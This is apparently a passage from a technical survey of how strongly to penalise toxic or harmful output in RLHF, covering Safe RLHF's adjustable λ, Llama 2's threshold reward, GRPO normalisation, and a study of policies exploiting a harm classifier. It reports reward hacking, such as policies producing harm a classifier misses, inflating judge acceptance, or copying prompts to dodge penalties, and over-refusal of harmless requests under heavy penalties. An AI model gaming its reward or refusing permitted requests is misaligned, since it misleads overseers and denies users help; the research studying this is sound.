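The log-sigmoid avoids rewarding harmless text for scoring as even safer, but it has no floor, so a rare, very toxic answer could still cause problems for the critic. A developer could add a floor far down the toxic end, for example by using the larger of $\ln(1-c)$ and −5. This would keep the reward between −5 and 0 and leave it unchanged for texts with a toxicity score below about 0.993, but all texts above that score would get the same penalty.

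## How strong to make the penalty: Safe RLHF and fixed weights

A penalty of any shape also needs a strength, λ. If λ is too small, the model keeps producing abuse, and if it is too large, vague answers and refusals earn the most reward. The right value depends on the scale of the other rewards, and it can change as the policy improves.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead set a limit on harm and had the training program adjust λ until the policy met it. Their penalty covers 14 categories of harmful answers. Hate speech and offensive language form one category, alongside others such as financial crime and animal abuse, so any conclusions about toxicity are partly inference.

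### A limit instead of a weight

Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team used these data to train two models, both built on LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, by minimising

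$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(s_wC(y_w))+\ln\sigma(s_lC(y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The cost therefore works much like a toxicity logit, with the boundary at 0.

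Ideally, every answer would have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to a value $\ell$ and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\ell\big)\Big\}$$

For any given λ, the policy maximises helpfulness minus a linear penalty, as in earlier sections. The limit affects the policy only through λ.

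This average can meet the limit even when a few answers are harmful. For example, eight answers with a cost of −5 and two clearly harmful ones with a cost of +5 average −3, which meets the strictest limit the team used.

### Three updates of λ

After each policy update, the program changes λ according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-\ell)$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. The team trained in three rounds, and in the third λ started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and the limit was −3. With those settings and invented average costs, three updates look like this:

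| Update | Average cost | Distance from limit | Change in $\ln\lambda$ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | +0.080 | 1.083 |
| 2 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +0.022 | 1.107 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | −0.089 | 1.013 |

The average cost was already negative before the first update, but it was above the limit, so λ rose. λ fell only once the policy was safer than the limit required.

Because λ also appears on the right-hand side, it rises faster than it falls. Starting from 1, λ would climb to about 62 if the average cost stayed 2 above the limit for 14 updates, but would fall only to 0.46 if the cost stayed 2 below the limit for as long. A policy that is slow to improve could therefore end up with a very large λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a language model on the same kind of constrained objective, caps the multiplier at a fixed value.

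λ has to be adjusted in small steps because its exact solution is extreme. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, points out that the objective is linear in λ when the policy is held fixed. The best λ is then zero if the policy meets the limit and as large as possible if it doesn't. The paper proposes a smoother objective, for which the best λ changes continuously with the average cost.

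Safe RLHF also softens large values in another way. The program divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ and splits the KL charge between reward and cost, so that in effect the policy maximises

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

In Safe RLHF, the weights on helpfulness and harm always add up to 1, and the weight on the KL term stays the same. Raising λ from 1 to 9 increases the weight on harm from 0.5 to 0.9 but cuts the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.1. A high λ therefore works mostly by reducing the weight on helpfulness. With a plain penalty, a high λ also outweighs the KL term, because the best policy depends on λ/β.

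### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. After three rounds, the share of answers to the team's evaluation prompts that annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model far more helpful than Alpaca. Each round also used new annotations and retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the adjustable λ.

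In a separate, more direct test of λ, the team trained policies on $R-\lambda C$ with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Alpaca's. They published the win rates only as a graph. With the two lowest weights and the three highest, the policy improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still outperformed them.

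An invented example shows why both extremes fail. A user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. One answer suggests secretly sedating the dog, another suggests talking to the owner and keeping a log for the council, and a third declines to discuss disputes between neighbours:

| Answer | $R$ | $C$ | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedate the dog | 5 | 4 | **4.6** | 3.0 | −3 |
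| Talk to the owner | 3 | −3 | 3.3 | **4.5** | 9 |
| Refusal | −2 | −9 | −1.1 | 2.5 | **16** |

The sensible answer has the highest total only if λ is between about 0.29 and 0.83. Above that range, the refusal has the highest total even though the sensible answer is also harmless, because the linear penalty keeps rewarding lower costs after an answer is already safe.

The shape of the penalty causes part of this problem. If the developer replaced $-C$ with the log-sigmoid $\ln\sigma(-C)$, the sensible answer would lose only 0.05 per unit of λ and would have the highest total at any λ from about 0.5 to 103. The exact strength of the penalty matters much less when the reward levels off for harmless answers.

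The comparison with Safe RLHF is less decisive than it looks. If its λ settles at some value, training with λ fixed at that value from the start, and with the same scaling, has the same theoretical optimum. Adjusting λ helps because one run can find a suitable value, while a developer using fixed weights has to try several. Perhaps a fixed weight of 0.7 or 1.5 would have matched Safe RLHF. The formula for the fixed-weight runs also doesn't divide by $1+\lambda$, so at λ = 100 the penalty may have overwhelmed the KL term as well as helpfulness. The team didn't report repeated runs.

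Safe RLHF also tested a safety classifier's logits as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model, which had learned from rankings as well as labels. A toxicity classifier usually learns only from labels, so an adjustable λ might work less well with one than it did in the main experiment.

### Choosing the limit

With Safe RLHF a developer no longer has to choose a weight but does have to choose a limit, and a limit on average toxicity can do harm of its own. In the "My new neighbour is" example, with 15% harmless mentions that score 0.3 and 5% abuse that scores 0.9, the reference model's average toxicity score is 0.09. With a linear penalty and $\beta=0.2$, the best policies for two stricter limits are:

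| Limit on average score | λ needed | Harmless mentions | Abuse | Share of the average due to harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 6.0% | 0.23% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 3.2% | 0.03% | 97% |

At a limit of 0.02, nine tenths of the remaining average already comes from harmless text. Tightening the limit removes most of the remaining abuse, but it also cuts the harmless mentions by nearly half. If the classifier scores most harmless text above the limit, λ could keep rising until training ends. A developer could avoid some of these problems by instead limiting the share of answers that score above 0.5, since harmless text below that score would not count.

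The step size would also need to change, because costs in Safe RLHF differ by several points, while toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1. If the average score is 0.05 and the limit is 0.02, a step size of 0.04 raises λ from 1 by only 0.12% in one update, and doubling λ would take about 400 updates.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) starts from false alarms in Safe RLHF's cost model. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response said this isn't realistic without a lockpick and recommended calling a locksmith. The cost model gave that response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues blame the model's sensitivity to keywords and the use of rankings in training. Five answers to one prompt yield five safety labels but ten comparisons,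 and each comparison pushes up the cost of one answer, even when both are safe.

They replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on labels alone, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues' test supports. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the classifiers and their training data differed.

Pandit and colleagues also went back to a fixed λ, in the objective

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\ell,\;0\big)$$

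The penalty is zero while the policy meets the limit and has full strength otherwise, so in effect λ still varies, but only between two values. The researchers prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A larger excess would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in helpfulness. (If rewards can also be as low as $-R_{\max}$, this reasoning requires λ to be twice as large.) With rewards between 0 and 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 50. In their experiments they used a moderate λ instead, for which the theorem gives a looser bound on the excess.

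Human judges preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this figure doesn't show which change helped.

Other successors keep an explicit limit but don't apply it to the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe. The same paper proposes leaving the model's weights unchanged and balancing reward against cost as the model generates text, which would let a developer correct a bad trade-off without retraining.

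### Llama 2's threshold

Meta avoided a weighted sum altogether when it trained the chat version of its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety ($R_s$) and one for helpfulness ($R_h$), both with scores between 0 and 1, where high is good. Meta's developers tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. PPO then used

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

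They converted $R_c$ to a logit and whitened it, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. $R_c$ uses only one of the two scores at a time, so there is no λ to choose.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so about one in nine answers below it was safe, and 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. On an untagged prompt, those unsafe answers would earn their full helpfulness score with no penalty, so whether they are penalized depends on how well the developers tagged the prompts.

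The threshold also creates a jump in the reward. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8. Its logit is 1.39 if its safety score is 0.16 but −1.82 if its safety score is 0.14, so a small drop in safety greatly reduces the reward, as it would under a step penalty. If the helpfulness score is 0.05, the same drop in safety raises the logit from −2.94 to −1.82, so the rule rewards a useless answer for being slightly less safe. A developer could prevent this by using the lower of the two scores whenever the safety score falls below the threshold.

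On tagged prompts, helpfulness adds nothing to the reward, so the rule is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and the prompt is tagged, a refusal that scores 0.99 for safety gets a higher reward than a clear and useful warning that scores 0.95.

### Penalties that overwhelm the reward

More recent experiments tested fixed penalties on narrower tasks. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to act as a therapist for simulated patients. A larger language model scored each conversation on nine therapeutic skills and raised up to four safety flags, for example when the therapist gave medical advice or failed to respond to a crisis. None of the flags concerns toxicity. The reward was the sum of the skill scores, each scaled between 0 and 1, minus λ for every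 flag.

The team tried λ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and chose 0.1. The table gives the judge's averages, with violations averaged over the four kinds of flag:

| Model | Skill | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained, λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Training on skill alone made the model slightly less safe, and adding a small penalty reversed that without any loss of skill. Clinicians who rated 20 conversations from each model found a smaller improvement, from 0.38 to 0.20.

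For λ of 0.2 and 1.0, Huang and colleagues reported only that the reward often became negative early on and that training became unstable. False alarms are a more plausible cause of the instability than negative rewards, which shouldn't matter in themselves because GRPO subtracts the group's average. On expert-labelled conversations, 53% of the judge's flags were wrong, so a heavy penalty would have punished many acceptable conversations.

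The negative rewards are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. The untrained model's skill scores add up to about 1.4, and its conversations averaged about 1.5 flags, so at λ = 0.2 its average reward would be about 1.1. If the program averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, the reward would be about −0.14, which fits the description better. The penalty would then be nine times as strong relative to the skills as the formula implies. Reusing a published λ therefore requires checking the scale of the reward it was used with.

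Several small penalties can also add up to a large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts. Rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, but penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, empty answers and similar faults could total 0.85, so the model risked losing more on an ambitious post than it could gain. It began to copy its prompt, and later the system prompt, instead of writing posts. Krishnan and Evans concluded that the model had learned to avoid penalties rather than to write well, and they recommend keeping the maximum combined penalty below half the typical reward.

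They didn't test that rule in a controlled experiment, and their figures are inconsistent. They give 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the total after they cut the penalties from 2.8. Their rule would limit the total to 0.4, half of 0.8, so 0.85 would still be too high. The general risk still applies to developers who add separate penalties for overlapping categories such as toxicity and insults.

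A heavy penalty usually encourages a chat model to stay safe by refusing requests. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, count overly cautious answers as reward hacking, along with answers that copy a good style but have little substance. They try to prevent both by training a reward model to ignore features irrelevant to human preferences, and by penalising answers whose internal representation in that model is far from those of the starting policy's answers.

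Better reward models help when the caution comes from reward model errors, as with the answer about the locksmith, but they can't fix a λ that is too high. A refusal contains no abuse, so even a perfect toxicity classifier would give it the best possible score. A strong enough penalty would then give refusal the highest reward on any question where a useful reply scores slightly above zero for toxicity. Developers can detect this by measuring how often the policy refuses a fixed set of harmless requests as they raise λ.

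### When λ cancels under GRPO

When the toxicity penalty is the only reward, λ has no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. With a helpfulness reward as well, the strength can matter. The reward of answer $i$ is then $r_i-\lambda P_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{(r_i-\bar r)-\lambda(P_i-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,P)+\lambda^2\sigma_P^2}}$$

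where $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ are the group's averages and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_P$ its standard deviations. If all answers are equally helpful, every term that contains $r$ is zero and λ still cancels. If helpfulness varies, the result depends on how $\lambda\sigma_P$ compares with $\sigma_r$. When $\lambda\sigma_P$ is much smaller, the advantages reflect helpfulness alone. When it is much larger, they reflect the penalty alone, and raising λ further has almost no effect. The strength matters most around $\lambda=\sigma_r/\sigma_P$.

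The next table shows the advantages of four answers that differ in both helpfulness and penalty. The crossover is at a λ of about 0.9:

| Answer | $r$ | $P$ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but abusive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 | −1.17 | −1.71 | −1.69 |
| Useful, quotes an insult | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
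| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | −1.49 | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

At λ = 0.1, training makes the abusive answer more likely. At λ = 1 it favours the useful answer that merely quotes an insult, and at λ = 10 it favours the refusal. Raising λ from 10 to 100 changes almost nothing. If λ were adjustable and the policy still exceeded the limit at λ = 10, the program would keep raising λ without making the updates any stronger.

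Differences in helpfulness also reduce the effect of classifier noise on the policy. If four harmless answers have toxicity scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 and their helpfulness varies as in the table, λ would have to be about 55 before the noise affected the update as much as helpfulness does. If the answers are equally helpful, the noise determines the whole update at any λ above zero.

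Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this cancellation seriously harmed training in a different setting. He trained language models to complete household tasks in a text-based game and added a small reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, all attempts in a group often failed, so little differed between them except the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. The size of the resulting advantages showed no trend across weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every policy ended up completing at most 1% of its tasks. Prediction accuracy approached 100% in such runs because the policies had learned to stay in situations they could predict.

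When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of a model trained without the extra reward. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's average, so a weak penalty has a weak effect again. However, λ then has to suit the scale of the other rewards, as it does under PPO.

GRPO can't correct a policy that already refuses every time, with or without the division. If all the answers in a group are the same refusal, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't update the policy. Krishnan and Evans had an equivalent problem with their social media model when, after about 100 steps of an early run, all eight posts in a batch consisted of the same headline and link, and learning stopped. Lowering λ at that point would not help, so a developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or find prompts that the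 policy still answers in more than one way.

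## Probability or yes/no verdict: a 2026 test of classifier exploitation

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When a classifier's score becomes a yes/no verdict, those differences often vanish because all the answers pass or all fail. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a policy by training the same model with either a classifier's probability or a yes/no verdict, set at a threshold of 0.5, as the reward. They kept the other settings the same. Their classifier judges harmful answers in general, so any conclusions about toxicity are partly inference.

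### Two rewards from one probability

The classifier is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) explains that a program sends Jev a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data.

Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether each of the policy's answers would meaningfully help cause harm to people, property or society. The question gave hateful or harassing content as one example of harm, alongside weapons, crime and self-harm. With $p$ for Jev's probability of harm, the two rewards for answers to harmful prompts are

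$$R_{\text{prob}}=1-p,\qquad R_{\text{cut}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Apart from the constant, the first reward is the linear penalty and the second is the step penalty, both with a strength of 1. An answer with a harm probability of 0.45 gets a reward of 0.55 with the linear penalty and 1 with the step penalty.

The policies were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already trained to follow instructions. Each run lasted 300 steps, and in each step the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests. For the other prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal, which was meant to stop the policy from refusing everything. The KL coefficient was only 0.001. Lee and colleagues ran each reward with two random seeds but tested the cut-off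 only on Llama.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

To check whether a policy had learned to exploit Jev's errors, Lee and colleagues had two other models, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score the answers written during training. Neither model's scores affected the reward. The main reference was Qwen3Guard, which sorts answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. Only the unsafe ones counted as harmful.

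The researchers looked for answers that the reference called harmful but to which Jev gave a harm probability below 0.07. They chose this limit with 100 human-labelled answers, on which Jev was at least 95% accurate whenever its confidence in either verdict was 0.93 or more. If $N_{\text{missed}}$ is the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed as safe, the two measures are

$$\text{share}=\frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{harmful}}},\qquad \text{amount}=\frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

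where $N_{\text{harmful}}$ counts the harmful answers and $N_{\text{all}}$ counts all answers to harmful prompts.

The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes can rise while the amount, measured as a percentage of all answers, falls. In the main run with the probability reward, about 103 of every 1,000 answers were harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed 15 of them. In the second half of training, about 30 of every 1,000 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 5. The share rose from 14% to 18%, while the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Both kinds of harm became rarer, but the harm that Jev could detect fell slightly faster than the harm it missed. Lee and colleagues call this concentration, and they count a run as exploitation only if the amount rises. A developer who looked only at the share might mistake concentration for exploitation.

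### What the cut-off changed

With the cut-off, the amount rose in both runs. The table gives the percentages for Llama in the first 50 steps and in the second half of training:

| Reward | Harmful answers | Share missed | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14 → 18 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 13 → 32 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Cut-off, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14 → 24 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
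| Cut-off, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10 → 30 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

The increases of 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points were both statistically significant. They understate the difference between the rewards because the probability runs had already improved more during the first 50 steps of training. In the second half of training, the cut-off policies produced three to seven times as much missed harm as the probability policies with the same seeds.

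Lee and colleagues trained eleven policies with Jev's probability as the reward, including the Qwen runs and some with other learning rates, other KL coefficients or an added helpfulness reward. Missed harm fell in all eleven according to Qwen3Guard, significantly in seven, and in ten according to gpt-oss. In both runs with the cut-off, missed harm rose according to gpt-oss.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the untrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of the requests, and the cut-off policies did so for 16.3% and 16.7%. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have seen only improvement. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the average harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022, an increase small enough to overlook.

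### Groups that teach the policy nothing

The cut-off left the policy with much less to learn from. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. Each run had about 3,840 harmful-prompt groups, so the policy could learn from roughly 300 of them with the cut-off and about 1,000 with the probability.

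An invented group shows how this can leave missed harm in place. Suppose the policy refuses a harmful request six times and gives harmful answers twice, and Jev detects only one of these:

| Answer | Harm probability | Advantage, probability reward | Advantage, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six refusals | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Harmful, missed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Harmful, detected | 0.80 | −2.64 | −2.65 |

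The cut-off makes the missed answer more likely by the same amount as the refusals. The probability reward also encourages it, though less.

The two rewards start to differ once the policy has stopped writing the kind of answer Jev detects. If a group contains seven refusals and one harmful answer that Jev missed, the probability reward gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65. The cut-off gives all eight answers the same reward, so the group does not correct the policy. This would explain why the probability runs reduced both kinds of harm, and why the harm Jev missed took longer to fall.

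The explanation assumes that missed answers score slightly higher than refusals. If Jev gave both 0.01, neither reward could separate them. Such ties are plausible because, according to Tang and Zheng, Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never go below 0.01. The rounding may also be why so many groups carried no signal even with the probability reward. For example, if Jev gives eight clear refusals 0.01 each, their rewards are identical.

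Lee and colleagues also describe the cut-off's signal as oversized. In groups with any signal, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 with the cut-off and 0.06 with the probability. But their training program divided the rewards by each group's standard deviation, which cancels differences in scale, just as it cancels the penalty strength when toxicity is the only reward. A typical advantage was therefore about the same size with either reward. A better explanation is that the two rewards differed in which groups had a signal and in how they ranked the answers.

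The same division also magnifies classifier noise. Jev's rounding removes gaps smaller than 0.01, but an ordinary toxicity classifier returns many more decimal places, so its scores will rarely tie and almost every group will produce an update.

Developers could round the toxicity scores, but they would lose some real information. The RoBERTa classifier's neutral probabilities for "I do not hate you" and for the death threat would both round to 1.00 at two decimals.

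### Refusals and helpfulness

The probability reward made the policies safer but less helpful. The next table gives percentages for the final version of each policy, with the two seeds separated by a slash. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so refusals there suggest over-penalisation. The last column shows how often, on ordinary instructions, gpt-oss preferred the policy's answers to the untrained model's.

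| Policy | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Cut-off | 16.3 / 16.7 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 6.8 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 50 |
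| Probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 10.0 / 20.8 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Probability and helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 24.4 / 10.4 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

On Llama, the probability reward did not increase refusals of harmless requests, but the answers became much worse. Their average length on ordinary instructions fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. The reward for harmless prompts probably caused this, because it only discouraged refusals. A one-line reply that technically complied received as high a reward as a careful explanation, and the KL coefficient was too small to keep the policy close to its original style.

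In theory, a step penalty should punish borderline text less than a linear one. The policies trained with the step penalty did refuse fewer XSTest requests than those trained with the linear one, but the gap was 3 of 250 requests with one seed and 11 with the other. On OR-Bench-Hard, neither group consistently refused fewer requests.

To recover the lost quality, Lee and colleagues changed the reward for harmless prompts to

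$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4}-p_{\text{ref}}$$

where $h$ is Jev's rating of the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the answer is a refusal. A very helpful answer now earns close to 1 and a useless refusal close to −1. The Llama policies then beat the untrained model, although their answers were still shorter, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. They also gave the fewest harmful answers on HarmBench. The Qwen policies improved too, but stayed below the untrained model.

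Over-refusal remained the main problem on Qwen. With the probability reward, one policy refused 77% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, even though training discouraged refusals of harmless prompts. With the helpfulness term, the policies from the two seeds refused 70% and 27%, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed.

Asking a second model about the uncertain answers did not help. In another set of runs, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a yes/no verdict whenever Jev's harm probability was between 0.07 and 0.93. On Llama, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%, and safety did not clearly improve. When people later checked a sample of such uncertain answers, they found that gpt-4o-mini had called 58% of the harmless ones harmful.

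The Qwen team had already seen a much more extreme version of this problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Outside its reasoning mode, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of these refusals may have been appropriate, since most of the test prompts were harmful, but the reward did not favour a helpful safe answer over a refusal.

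The team's second reward started from a helpfulness score $w$ and lowered it for unsafe answers and refusals:

$$R=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,w) & \text{if unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,w) & \text{if a refusal}\\ w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With this reward, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and another guard model, WildGuard, rated 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. A larger Qwen model rated 86.5% safe. The safety verdict was still yes/no here, so the earlier refusals came from the missing helpfulness reward rather than the cut-off.

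### How much the comparison can support

The evidence for a rise in missed harm comes mostly from other models, and people often disagreed with their labels. Two annotators checked 200 answers from late in two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had passed with high confidence and Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 8 of the 60 (13%), including 2 of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe.

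The audit did not include the cut-off runs. If about one in nine of their missed answers was actually harmful too, the rise of 1.5 to 1.7 points would shrink to about 0.2. The proportion could well be higher, because a policy that exploits Jev more may also write more clearly harmful answers.

The human labels are also uncertain. The two annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They never both called the same missed answer harmful, so one designated annotator's opinion settled the disagreements. This uncertainty weakens the finding that two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each detected only one of the ten confidently passed answers with a final label of harmful. The judges may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, or they may agree with the other annotator that the answers were not harmful.

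Classifiers seem to share blind spots. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, and Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, also missed 15 of those 30. If their errors were independent, they would have had about 3 in common. If the reference models miss the same answers as Jev, they will underestimate the amount of missed harm.

Lee and colleagues split the prompts by subject after seeing the results. The rise under the cut-off was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points for the rest. Health requests made up only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so about two thirds of the total rise came from the other subjects, where it could have been due to chance. The change on health prompts was not significant when measured with gpt-oss. The researchers published no separate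 figures for hateful or harassing answers, the category closest to toxicity.

Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts, but two seeds give little indication of how another run would turn out. One probability policy gave harmful answers to 3.3% of HarmBench requests at step 100, 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. At step 200, a cut-off policy was down to 7.0%, so the ranking of the rewards on HarmBench could depend on when training stops.

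The effect may also be specific to Llama. In runs where gpt-4o-mini gave a yes/no verdict on every answer to a harmful prompt, missed harm rose on Llama, though not significantly, and fell slightly on Qwen. Both policies have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights.

A probability reward does not guarantee safety either. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with WildGuard's probabilities in place of Jev's. Missed harm stayed flat when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss it rose in both runs, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the increase were of a kind that Qwen3Guard rarely labels unsafe, so the researchers would have missed the rise if they had used Qwen3Guard alone.

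The quality of the classifier may therefore matter as much as the form of the reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models with GRPO on school mathematics, with a language model judging the answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, while real accuracy barely improved. Policies generally exploited more accurate judges less (rank correlation −0.69 across 12 combinations of policy and judge). Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy.

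Before training, Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than WildGuard's on human-labelled answers, but that calibration may not hold during reinforcement learning, which changes the texts the classifier has to score. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests Jev on political science data, points out that probabilities calibrated on one set of texts may not be calibrated on another.

### The chance of a mixed group

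The training signal also disappears when a policy nearly always gives harmful answers, which is a more serious problem than a group of identical refusals. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with yes/no safety rewards to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, about half the groups of eight answers to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe.

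The chance of a useful group follows from a short calculation. Suppose the policy answers a prompt safely with probability $p$ (here the chance of a safe answer, not Jev's score), and GRPO draws $G$ answers independently. All of them are safe with probability $p^G$, and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. Only the remaining groups contain both kinds:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, the chance that all eight are unsafe is $0.95^8$, or 66.3%. The chance that all eight are safe is negligible, so about 34% of groups are mixed. The table shows how quickly this falls for harder prompts:

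| Chance of a safe answer | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
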